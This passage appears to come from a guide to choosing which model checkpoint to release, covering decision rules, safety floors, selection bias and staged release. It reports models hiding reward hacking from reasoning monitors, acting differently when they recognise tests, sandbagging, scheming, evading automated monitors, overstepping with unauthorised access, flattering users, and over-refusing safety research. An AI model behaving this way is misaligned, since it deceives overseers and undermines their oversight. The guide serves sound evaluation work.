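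Nietert and Kuhn measured success by regret, which favours a method designed to minimise it. A developer who cares about the total harm in the worst scenario would need a different comparison. The simple method also matched the regret-based one up to a constant factor and was easier to compute, so minimax regret isn't the only method with the advantage. For choosing a checkpoint, the result is most relevant when many scenarios involve large losses that no candidate can avoid, because regret subtracts those shared losses. It subtracts much less when most of the loss depends on which candidate the developer picks.

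## What to do when the rules disagree

In the invented table, each rule selects a different candidate.

| Candidate | Ordinary chat (90% of use) | Agent tasks (8%) | Misuse (2%) | Selected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 60 | Expected loss |
| B | 6 | 20 | 50 | Worst case |
| C | 3 | 12 | 56 | Minimax regret |

Checkpoint A causes the least harm if usage matches the estimated shares, B limits the harm in the worst scenario, and C is never far behind the best candidate. The developer can often rule out some candidates before deciding which of these properties matters most.

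### Dropping candidates that are worse everywhere

Suppose the developer also has a candidate E, with losses of 4, 14 and 58. C dominates E because it does better in all three scenarios, so the developer can drop E under any of the rules.

None of A, B and C dominates another, because each has the lowest loss in one scenario. But C nearly dominates B. Its loss is lower in ordinary chat and on agent tasks, and higher only under misuse (56 versus 50).

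Noise makes dominance hard to establish. To show that C dominates E, the developer has to compare them in three scenarios. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting C's advantage, and the tests are independent, all three will detect it only about half the time. Comparing many pairs of candidates also raises the chance of a false result. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six open models on 1,497 questions and concludes that rankings of pairs are reliable only if the analysis matches answers question by question and corrects for the number of comparisons. When in doubt, the developer can keep a candidate, since the only downside is more testing.

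The developer can also compare how losses vary from session to session. Checkpoint X has first-order stochastic dominance over checkpoint Y if, for every level of loss, X exceeds that level no more often than Y does. Anyone who wants less harm should then prefer X. Second-order dominance, a weaker condition, requires that X's average loss over its worst 1% of sessions is no higher than Y's, and that the same holds for every other percentage. If it does, anyone who wants less harm and dislikes risk should prefer X.

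Suppose two checkpoints each complete 1,000 sessions.

| Loss in a session | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 970 | 990 |
| 1 (minor failure) | 30 | 5 |
| 10 (severe failure) | 0 | 5 |

Neither checkpoint has first-order dominance, because X fails more often but Y fails more severely. X has second-order dominance. Its average loss is 1 over its worst ten sessions and 0.03 over all 1,000, compared with 5.5 and 0.055 for Y. If Y had only two severe failures and no minor ones, its total loss would be 20, below X's 30, and neither would have second-order dominance.

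### Dominance in model benchmarks

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, used these ideas to rank language models on several metrics at once. They first combined the metrics into one score per answer, which they call a metrics portfolio:

R = exp(Σ λᵢ log Fᵢ(*m*ᵢ))

Here *m*ᵢ is the answer's score on metric *i*, Fᵢ converts it to a percentile among the answers of all the models, and λᵢ is the metric's weight. With two equally weighted metrics, an answer at the 50th percentile on both gets 0.5, while an answer at the 90th and 10th percentiles gets 0.3.

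Complete dominance is rare, so the team measured how far each pair of models departs from it. Their ratio is 0 if the first model dominates completely and 1 if the second does. They averaged each model's ratios against all the others, ranked the models by that average, and used 1,000 random resamples of the data to judge which differences were significant.

They tested 12 models on following instructions, using eight automatic metrics and 5,000 examples. Flan-T5, an open model from Google, came close to last under the dominance rankings but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure that counts how often a model beats the others and ignores how badly it loses. The dominance rankings also agreed better with rankings based on ChatGPT's scores for the same answers. That comparison favours their method, however, because they also ranked the ChatGPT scores by second-order dominance.

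In a second test, on toxic language, first-order and second-order dominance ranked the five models the same way on the full set of prompts, even though second-order dominance gives more weight to the worst answers.

The portfolio has two weaknesses as a way to choose a release. Percentiles reflect only an answer's rank, so a catastrophic answer counts little more than a bad one if both are near the bottom. The percentiles and average ratios also depend on which other models are compared, so adding or removing a candidate that wouldn't be chosen could change which of the others is, as it can under minimax regret.

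Later work addresses other limits of the method. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) compares the metrics jointly, because a single combined score doesn't capture how they depend on one another. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) avoids weighting the metrics and keeps every option that no other option dominates, so several may remain.

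Garces Arias and colleagues compared human writing with five methods of choosing a model's next word, using 50 prompts. They found that none of the five methods dominated human writing. But the result would stop being significant if more than one prompt came from outside the population they meant to sample, so 50 prompts would be too few for a release decision.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used first-order dominance in training. A model with 3 billion weights was rewarded for giving less harmful answers than its starting version across the whole range of harm, instead of only on average. The paper then compared it with a model trained by Safe RLHF, an established method that limits average harm. On harmful prompts from outside the training data, a version that treated all levels of harm equally won 38.0% of comparisons and lost 39.8%. A version that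 gave more weight to the worst answers won 28.0% and lost 19.9%, with ties in the rest. These are averages over only three seeds, but they suggest that the extra weight on the worst answers helped more than dominance itself.

### Setting safety floors

A safety floor is a limit that a candidate must meet in a given scenario before the developer considers its other scores. If the developer allows a loss of at most 25 on agent tasks, A is eliminated. Expected loss then selects C, with 4.78 compared with B's 8.00. With only B and C left, minimax regret still selects C, whose largest regret is 6 compared with B's 8. The worst-case rule still selects B.

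Applying the floor means choosing C, whose expected loss is 0.28 higher than A's. Over ten million sessions, that adds 280 units of loss, or about 280 hours of users' lost work. But the developer avoids a candidate that does much worse on agent tasks.

Whoever sets the floor may in effect choose the model. Under the expected-loss rule, any floor on agent tasks from 12 to just under 30 leads to C, but a floor of 55 on misuse would remove A and C and leave only B. A team that has already seen the results could pick a floor that selects the model it prefers. People who did not train the candidates should therefore set the floors before testing.

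A natural choice is to set the limits at the current model's losses, which in the earlier example were 5 in ordinary chat, 25 on agent tasks and 58 under misuse. If every candidate must match the current model in each scenario, only C passes. But standards can slip if each release only has to match the last one approximately. If tests let through a model that is two units worse each time, losses could rise by 20 units over ten releases. A fixed limit prevents this, and it also works if the current model was never good enough.

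Candidates near the limit may pass or fail by chance. Suppose every failure counts as one unit and the developer tests 10,000 agent sessions. If A's true loss is 30, it will still score within the limit of 25 about one time in five, and if B's true loss is 20, it will exceed the limit about one time in nine.

A stricter rule would require the upper 95% bound on the loss to be no higher than 25, which allows at most 16 failures in 10,000 sessions. A would almost never pass, and C would pass about nine times in ten. But B would pass only about one time in five, even though its true loss meets the limit. With 40,000 sessions, B would pass about two times in three.

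The stricter approach makes sense for severe or irreversible harm, where releasing a bad model is much worse than rejecting a good one. For minor failures, the measured loss may be enough. In either case, the developer should decide beforehand how many extra sessions a borderline candidate will get. If the developer kept retesting A, each time on 10,000 new sessions, until it scored 25 or less, A would pass within five attempts more than two-thirds of the time.

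### The GPT-4o update

Floors protect only against failures that the developer thought to measure. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case where good test results hid a serious fault.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By that Sunday, OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

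The update's offline evaluations, which test a model before users see it, generally looked good. OpenAI had also run A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

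At the time, OpenAI had safety tests that could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to this even when A/B tests look good and the evidence of a problem is indirect or comes from testers' impressions.

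In terms of the decision table, sycophancy was a missing column, so no rule for combining the other columns could have detected it, and a higher average score would not have ruled it out. The A/B tests could also have been misleading, because users may approve of a model that agrees with them. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards for this update, and its A/B tests used the same kind of rating, so both training and testing could have favoured agreeable answers.

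One case can't show that testers' impressions are usually right, and OpenAI does not report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose that one update in 20 has a serious fault, and that testers raise concerns about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones. Only about 12% of the updates that worried them would then be faulty. Blocking every such update would hold back many sound ones, but ignoring the concerns would miss most of the faults.

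A vague concern is better used as a reason to run a specific test. In this case, the developer could have asked the testers for examples and measured how often each version agreed with users who were wrong. If the concern involves severe harm and nobody can test it in time, delaying the release may be safer. By recording testers' concerns and their outcomes, the developer would eventually learn how much weight to give such concerns.

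### Testing where the choice could change

More tests help only if they could change which checkpoint the developer chooses, and the scenario where they would is not always the most alarming one. Suppose the developer uses the expected-loss rule, counts every failure as one unit of loss, and has tested each candidate in 10,000 sessions per scenario. The table shows how much noise each scenario adds to the comparison between A and C.

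| Scenario | Standard error of the difference in loss | Share of use | Standard error added to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 2.0 | 90% | 1.80 |
| Agent tasks | 6.5 | 8% | 0.52 |
| Misuse | 10.8 | 2% | 0.22 |

Most of the uncertainty comes from ordinary chat, even though both candidates do well there, because chat accounts for so much of their use. The combined standard error is about 1.9, far larger than A's lead of 0.28. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lead that small, the developer would need about 6.4 million sessions per candidate, even if it divided them among the scenarios as efficiently as possible. Testing on that scale would hardly be worthwhile to avoid a loss of 280 units over ten million sessions of use.

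Checking the shares of use would take less work. A random sample of 10,000 logged sessions would measure the current share of agent tasks to within about half a percentage point, enough to tell 8% from the 9.4% at which C overtakes A. It would not show how that share will change after the release.

The most useful test depends on the rule. Under the worst-case rule, it is the one that distinguishes B from C under misuse, although it takes about 230,000 sessions per candidate. If the test showed that C was no worse than B under misuse, C would dominate B, and the worst-case and minimax-regret rules would both select C.

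When the floor limits the loss on agent tasks to 25, the important measurement is A's loss on those tasks. If the true loss is 30, about 66,000 agent sessions would give an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds the limit. If the developer instead requires candidates to prove that they meet the limit, A is already ruled out and needs no further testing.

Choosing the next measurement is an established research problem. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) cites work on active ranking from 2011 and active testing from 2021. A release decision doesn't require a full ranking, because the developer can stop comparing two candidates once it is clear that neither will be released.

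### Keeping the current model or training more candidates

The developer can also keep the current model. In the example, its expected loss is 7.66, lower than B's 8.00 but higher than A's or C's. C beats the current model in every scenario, so there is little reason to keep the current one. But if C did not exist and A failed the floor, keeping the current model would be better on average than releasing B. A developer can also release a new model to a few users first, which is less of a commitment than replacing the old one.

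Some developers keep an earlier checkpoint unless a later one is clearly better. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes a final stage of pretraining on about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). The developers discarded the checkpoints from this stage because they showed no clear improvement on benchmarks over the previous stage. This rule is simple, but it could discard a safer checkpoint that has the same benchmark scores.

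Training more seeds gives the developer more candidates. In Chang and colleagues' models, the rate of failing to refuse had a standard deviation of about 2.1 points across seeds. If the developer's seeds varied as much and it could measure every rate exactly, the best of five seeds would have a rate about 2.4 points below the average, and the best of ten about 3.2 points below, so doubling the number of runs would gain less than a point. More seeds also would not remove weaknesses that all the candidates inherit from their base model.

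The developer should be careful about choosing a base checkpoint before post-training, because post-training can change how the checkpoints rank. In *MaP*, Wang and colleagues gave 12 small models the same fine-tuning and compared their rankings before and after. When they scored one answer per question before fine-tuning, half of the pairs changed order, which is no better than chance. When they took 16 answers per question and counted a question as solved if any was right, only 23% of the pairs changed order. If the developer can afford it, post-training several base checkpoints and comparing the finished models is safer.

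### Averaging the weights of several checkpoints

Another option is to average the candidates' weights to make a single new model. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this at the end of pretraining for a model with 688 billion weights. The company averaged the last six checkpoints, which spanned only about 8 billion of the roughly 8.2 trillion pretraining tokens, and counted the later ones more heavily. SK Telecom states that the merged model was stronger than any of the six, but gives no scores with this claim. It then post-trained the merged model, so the result doesn't show what happens when a developer averages finished chat models.

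The argument for averaging is that each checkpoint's weights contain some random error from the latest training steps. If these errors were independent, averaging N checkpoints would divide the variance of the error by N. But neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training, so the real reduction is probably smaller.

Wang and colleagues measured how steadily scores rose during training, using a rank correlation that is 1 when every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one. Averaging four checkpoints raised the correlation on 13 of 14 benchmarks (from 0.24 to 0.75 on RACE, a reading test) and lowered it slightly on MMLU. Averaging more checkpoints did not always help. On HumanEval, a programming test, the correlation was 0.79 with eight checkpoints but 0.39 with twelve. These results show that averaging can make scores steadier, not that it makes a model better or safer.

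Averaging works best for closely related models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier findings that models from the same training path can be averaged with very little performance loss. Models from different bases need neuron alignment before averaging, which matches neurons with similar functions across the two networks.

Averaging the weights of two models that behave identically can produce a model that behaves differently. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, so that *y* = *w*₁*w*₂*x*. With weights of either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the output equals the input. The average of those two sets of weights is (0, 0), and a model with those weights always outputs zero.

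Release candidates that share a base model are much more alike than this, so an averaged model is less likely to fail completely. But the developer can't calculate the averaged model's losses from those of the candidates. A, B and C have losses of 30, 20 and 12 on agent tasks, but their averaged model would not necessarily have the mean loss of 20.7. It could also refuse fewer harmful requests than any of the three.

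Research on averaging provides little evidence about this risk. Wang and colleagues tested general ability, knowledge, mathematics and programming, and SK Telecom reports no safety comparison between the merged model and the six checkpoints. A developer who averages candidates should therefore test the result as a new model in every scenario, including those where all the original candidates met the floor.

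## Retesting and releasing the chosen model

Suppose ten candidates each have a true score of 70%, and the developer measures each one with a standard error of 1.4 points. The highest of the ten measured scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true score, or about 72.2%. Each measurement is unbiased, but picking the highest introduces a bias because that score is usually one that came out too high by chance. Statisticians often call this the winner's curse.

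### How much of the lead is luck

The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates. The table assumes that the candidates are equally good and that chance affects each score independently.

| Candidates | Winner's average error, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.5 |

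The winner's score is overstated by less when all the candidates answer the same questions, because an unusually easy set raises every score without giving any candidate an advantage. If each pair disagreed as often as the two models in the earlier 1,000-question example, the winner among ten candidates would score about 1.1 points too high instead of 2.2.

The same problem affects safety floors. Suppose ten candidates each have a true loss of 30 per 10,000 agent sessions, with each failure counting as one unit, and the developer tests each candidate on 10,000 sessions. If the limit is a measured loss of 25, there is about a 90% chance that at least one candidate will pass.

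When the candidates really do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If true scores and errors both follow bell curves, a good estimate is

expected true lead = measured lead × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here the lead is the winner's margin over the average candidate, τ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores, and σ is the standard error of each measured score. With a τ of 1 point and a σ of 1.4 points, a winner that scored three points above average is probably only about one point better than average.

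### Testing the winner on new questions

The formula needs a value for τ, which the developer can estimate only roughly from a handful of candidates. Retesting the winner on questions that were not used to choose it is more direct. The new score is unbiased because the luck that helped the candidate win does not carry over to new questions.

The developer should report the new score by itself. Averaging it with the old one only halves the error. In the first example, with equally large tests, the combined score would still be about 1.1 points too high.

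Setting questions aside for the retest leaves fewer for choosing the model. This matters little when the candidates tie, since a few more questions would rarely have separated them. The reserved questions also have to differ from the training data in wording, not just in numbering. The early version of Teke's chat model that passed a safety test by learning its wording would have passed any retest that reused the same phrasing.

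A lower score on the retest is normal and no reason to switch candidates. The release decision depends on whether the model still meets the safety floors and does at least as well as the model it would replace. If the developer instead retested all ten candidates and released the one that scored highest, the retest would become a second selection, and the winner's score would be too high for the same reason as before.

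### Selecting with a test and training against it

Some tests check for misalignment, which is behavior the developer would not want, perhaps occurring only when the model expects not to be caught. A developer can use such a test to reject finished models or add it to training as a penalty. Both uses favor models that pass, but they can have very different results.

Imagine a developer whose training methods produce an aligned model 10% of the time. Its alignment test is right 90% of the time, for aligned and misaligned models alike. Of 1,000 models trained independently, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. So would 90 of the 900 misaligned models. A developer who kept training new models until one passed would therefore release an aligned model 50% of the time, after five or six attempts on average.

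Now suppose the developer penalises the model during training whenever it fails the test. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty, so if a misaligned model can learn to pass with a small change that leaves the rest of its behaviour alone, training may find that change. Nearly every model would then pass, but still only 10% would be aligned, which would make the test useless. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it.

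Selection avoids this because it doesn't change the weights. Choosing one of ten candidates also transfers at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information from the test to the model, whereas training can apply a penalty many thousands of times.

The 50% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, but release candidates are not, because they usually share a base model and most of their data. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that all of them are aligned, and otherwise none is. Retraining until one passes would then not help, because some model would eventually pass in either case, and the chance that it was aligned would still be 10%.

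In that extreme case, each failure before the first pass lowers the chance that the candidates are aligned. If the test's errors are independent, that chance is 50% when the first candidate passes, 10% when one fails before the first pass, and about 1% when two fail. Real candidates fall between the extremes, so a developer who finds serious misalignment in one checkpoint should become more suspicious of the others, including any that pass.

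The starting figures may also be too optimistic. If only 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, only about 2% of the models that pass will be aligned. Better tests would help more than extra attempts. In the original example, requiring a model to pass two tests with independent errors would raise the aligned share of passing models from 50% to 90%, but would take about 11 attempts on average.

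Nor is the line between selection and training as sharp as the example makes it. Developers use the results of one run to plan the next, so a test they never train on can still influence the training. And ordinary training already rewards some behaviour, such as honesty, that an alignment test might measure. The general relation is

odds of alignment after passing = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

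Training on a test usually makes it worse at distinguishing aligned models from misaligned ones, but it could also make a model more likely to be aligned before it is tested. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% but made the test worthless, the developer would still do better than with selection alone. So training on an alignment signal isn't always a mistake, but the developer then needs a different test to find out whether it worked.

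### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, in which a model takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which reports Google's analysis of a small training run where a penalty accidentally affected this written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model.

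Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

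If the number of hacks rose as much as the signs of them, there were roughly 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks that the model discussed fell slightly, from about 89 to 80, while those it did not discuss rose from about 11 to 46.

A developer who compared this run's first and last checkpoints by searching their reasoning for suspicious words would have preferred the last one, even though it apparently hacked more. This was a single small run, so the size of the effect may differ in other runs.

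Anthropic made a related mistake at a larger scale. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error let the reward code read the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected training on operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets. When candidates come from training runs with different exposure to such an error, comparing their written reasoning could favour the one that had learned to reveal less.

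### Keeping audits out of training

To limit this kind of problem, Anthropic splits its alignment data into three parts, modelled on the usual training, validation and test sets.

- The outer layer serves as the test set. It consists of monitoring during training, audits of the model's behaviour and monitoring after deployment. Anthropic does not train against these or use them to try out fixes.
- When the outer layer reveals a problem, Anthropic builds a simple, fixed evaluation that recreates it. This is the validation set, and staff can run it repeatedly while they develop a fix.
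- The training data for the fix come from a third source, different from both.

One model too often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance between existing datasets on safe agent behaviour, which made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Rebalancing the datasets reduced the refusals without any direct training on safety research requests. A fix for blackmail by AI agents took several months and used data very unlike the evaluation. Anthropic has not tried to fix some other problems, including models reporting wrongdoing on their own initiative, because it has not studied the causes closely enough to do so in a principled way.

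Anthropic acknowledges that the separation is imperfect because the outer layer's findings still affect training indirectly. Each problem that staff notice and fix makes the next model a little more likely to pass the same audit. Anthropic considers the overall risk of overfitting to its alignment evaluations low, but it is assessing its own process.

A held-out audit also loses some of its value when the developer uses it to choose among candidates. The best audit result tends to overstate how good the checkpoint is, for the same reason that a winning benchmark score does. The developer can address this by dividing the audit scenarios in advance, using some to choose a checkpoint and the rest to test only the winner.

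### Candidates that recognise tests

New questions don't help if the model can tell that they are a test. Suppose candidate F cheats in 2% of sessions when it recognises a test and in 30% otherwise, and it recognises 80% of tests. Its measured rate is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%

Candidate G cheats in 10% of sessions whether or not it recognises a test. Candidate F wins the comparison, but if it never mistakes real sessions for tests, it cheats three times as often as G in use. A retest of the same kind would then confirm the wrong choice. In peralice's small experiment, Claude Fable 5.2's response to a mention of a benchmark suggested that this danger is real.

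*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a study of whether Google's models secretly work against their users, notes in its discussion that recognising a test sometimes made the models act more safely and sometimes less safely. In some cases, a model concluded that it was being tested on its ability to deceive and that it should pass. Removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the prompt reduced sabotage, so part of the measured misbehaviour may have been a response to those cues.

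Developers' system cards have begun to include measures of whether a model suspects it is being tested. The simplest measure is how often the model's reasoning mentions that it may be in a test, but this misses suspicions the model doesn't write down. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also estimated this unwritten awareness. It then inhibited the internal activity patterns that represent being tested, and repeated its behavioural audits and its tests of deception and sycophancy. If a model behaves worse when those patterns are weaker, its ordinary results probably made it look better behaved than it is.

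Tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite problem, because a model that deliberately does badly appears safer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

These methods are still new, and weakening a pattern of activity can change more than the model's awareness of tests. A developer can also run a simpler check, giving each candidate the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. If one candidate's loss changes much more than the others', its test results are a poorer guide to its behaviour in use. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, also gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested.

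### Relying on the tests of a similar model

Because all this testing is expensive, a company may want to use a sibling checkpoint's results in place of the chosen model's. European rules allow this to a limited extent. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. The chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, requires a company to complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market, but the company need not repeat parts of that model's earlier assessments that still apply.

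The code also relaxes two requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the company need not publish a summary of its report on such a model or use independent outside evaluators. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, whether a model counts as similarly safe depends on comparable benchmark performance and similar characteristics, such as architecture. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the rules, gives the example of a company that trains three related models at once and uses its demonstration that one is safe to cover the others.

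Tied scores and a shared architecture aren't enough for a checkpoint to qualify, because the model it is compared with must also meet certain conditions. That model must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, with its risks found acceptable and a report sent to the EU's AI Office. The company must also know enough about that model's design and behaviour, which the code assumes it does for its own models. A developer therefore can't run part of the assessment on one unreleased candidate and use the result to excuse another.

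The code applies the comparison to one systemic risk at a time and to a single version of each model. This prevents a developer from combining the best results of several checkpoints into an imaginary reference model. The code's definition of a similar model covers propensities (how a model tends to behave) as well as capabilities.

Benchmark scores are weak evidence of how a model tends to behave, and checkpoints that share a base model can still differ in how often they refuse, as they did in Chang and colleagues' experiments. Developers therefore still need to measure the chosen checkpoint's own failure rates, even where the code would excuse them from outside evaluation.

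### Releasing in stages

Some failures appear only in real use. Anthropic found the most concerning behaviour in early versions of Claude Mythos Preview when its own staff used the model for complex work, not through its evaluations. In response, it added training tasks that penalised actions such as unauthorised access or destructive deletion. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic drew on pilots inside the company and with outside users who had opted in.

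Google also released Gemini 4 Argon gradually. On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that only selected users were getting the model. Two weeks later, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced that it was available to everyone.

Suppose the developer chooses C from the invented table and first releases it to a small share of users. C's expected loss on agent tasks is 12 per 10,000 sessions. If every failure counts as one unit, the first 1,000 agent sessions should produce one or two failures. The developer decides in advance to withdraw the model if there are six or more. If the estimate is right, the developer would withdraw it only about 0.15% of the time. If the tests missed something and the true loss is 100 per 10,000, those 1,000 sessions would produce about ten failures on average, and the developer would withdraw the model about 93% of the time.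 Over ten million sessions of all kinds, that model would have caused about 8,000 failures on agent tasks.

It takes much longer to confirm that C is better than the current model, whose loss on agent tasks is 25. The formula for comparing failure rates gives about 17,000 agent sessions with each model, or about 214,000 sessions of all kinds. The developer should assign users to the two models at random. Volunteers and selected customers may use a model differently from everyone else, so a difference in results could come from the users rather than the models.

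A staged release will miss most very rare failures. If a severe failure happens once in 100,000 agent sessions, there is only about a 16% chance of seeing it in 17,000 sessions. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the full release, as the EU code also requires. Monitors may also miss failures that do occur. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. Counting only flagged sessions could favour a model that hides its failures, so people should also review a random sample of unflagged sessions.

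To roll back quickly, the developer needs the old model ready to run and someone with the authority to restore it. Even then, OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. A rollback stops further harm but does not undo earlier harm, and a developer who has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. The developer therefore has to rely mostly on tests before release when the possible harms are severe or irreversible, and for any open release.

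### What to record

Many of the safeguards in this process work only if the developer makes certain decisions before seeing the results. Others can check the timing if the developer keeps a dated record of those decisions where the team that trained the candidates can't alter it.

| What to record | When to fix it |
|---|---|
| The candidates, including rejected ones, and why each is on the list | Before calculating losses or regrets |
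| The scenarios, their shares of use and the weights for different harms | Before testing |
| The safety floors and the selection rule | Before testing |
| The questions reserved for the retest and the standard for passing | Before choosing a winner |
| The size of each release stage and the grounds for a rollback | Before release |

The record should include every candidate's results, since a reader can't judge how much luck helped the winner without knowing how many others it beat. It should also note any later change to these decisions, with the date and the reason. If testers find a new kind of failure, for example, adding a scenario may be the right response, but a reader should be able to see that the developer added it after learning how the candidates performed.

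Someone who did not train the model should review the record before release. At Anthropic, a separate team critiqued the report on Claude Opus 4.6's dangerous capabilities before the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's scaling policy decided which safeguards the model needed. Companies that sign the EU code must keep risk management records for at least ten years, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. After release, the developer can compare the predicted losses and shares of use with the actual ones and correct its estimates before the next choice.
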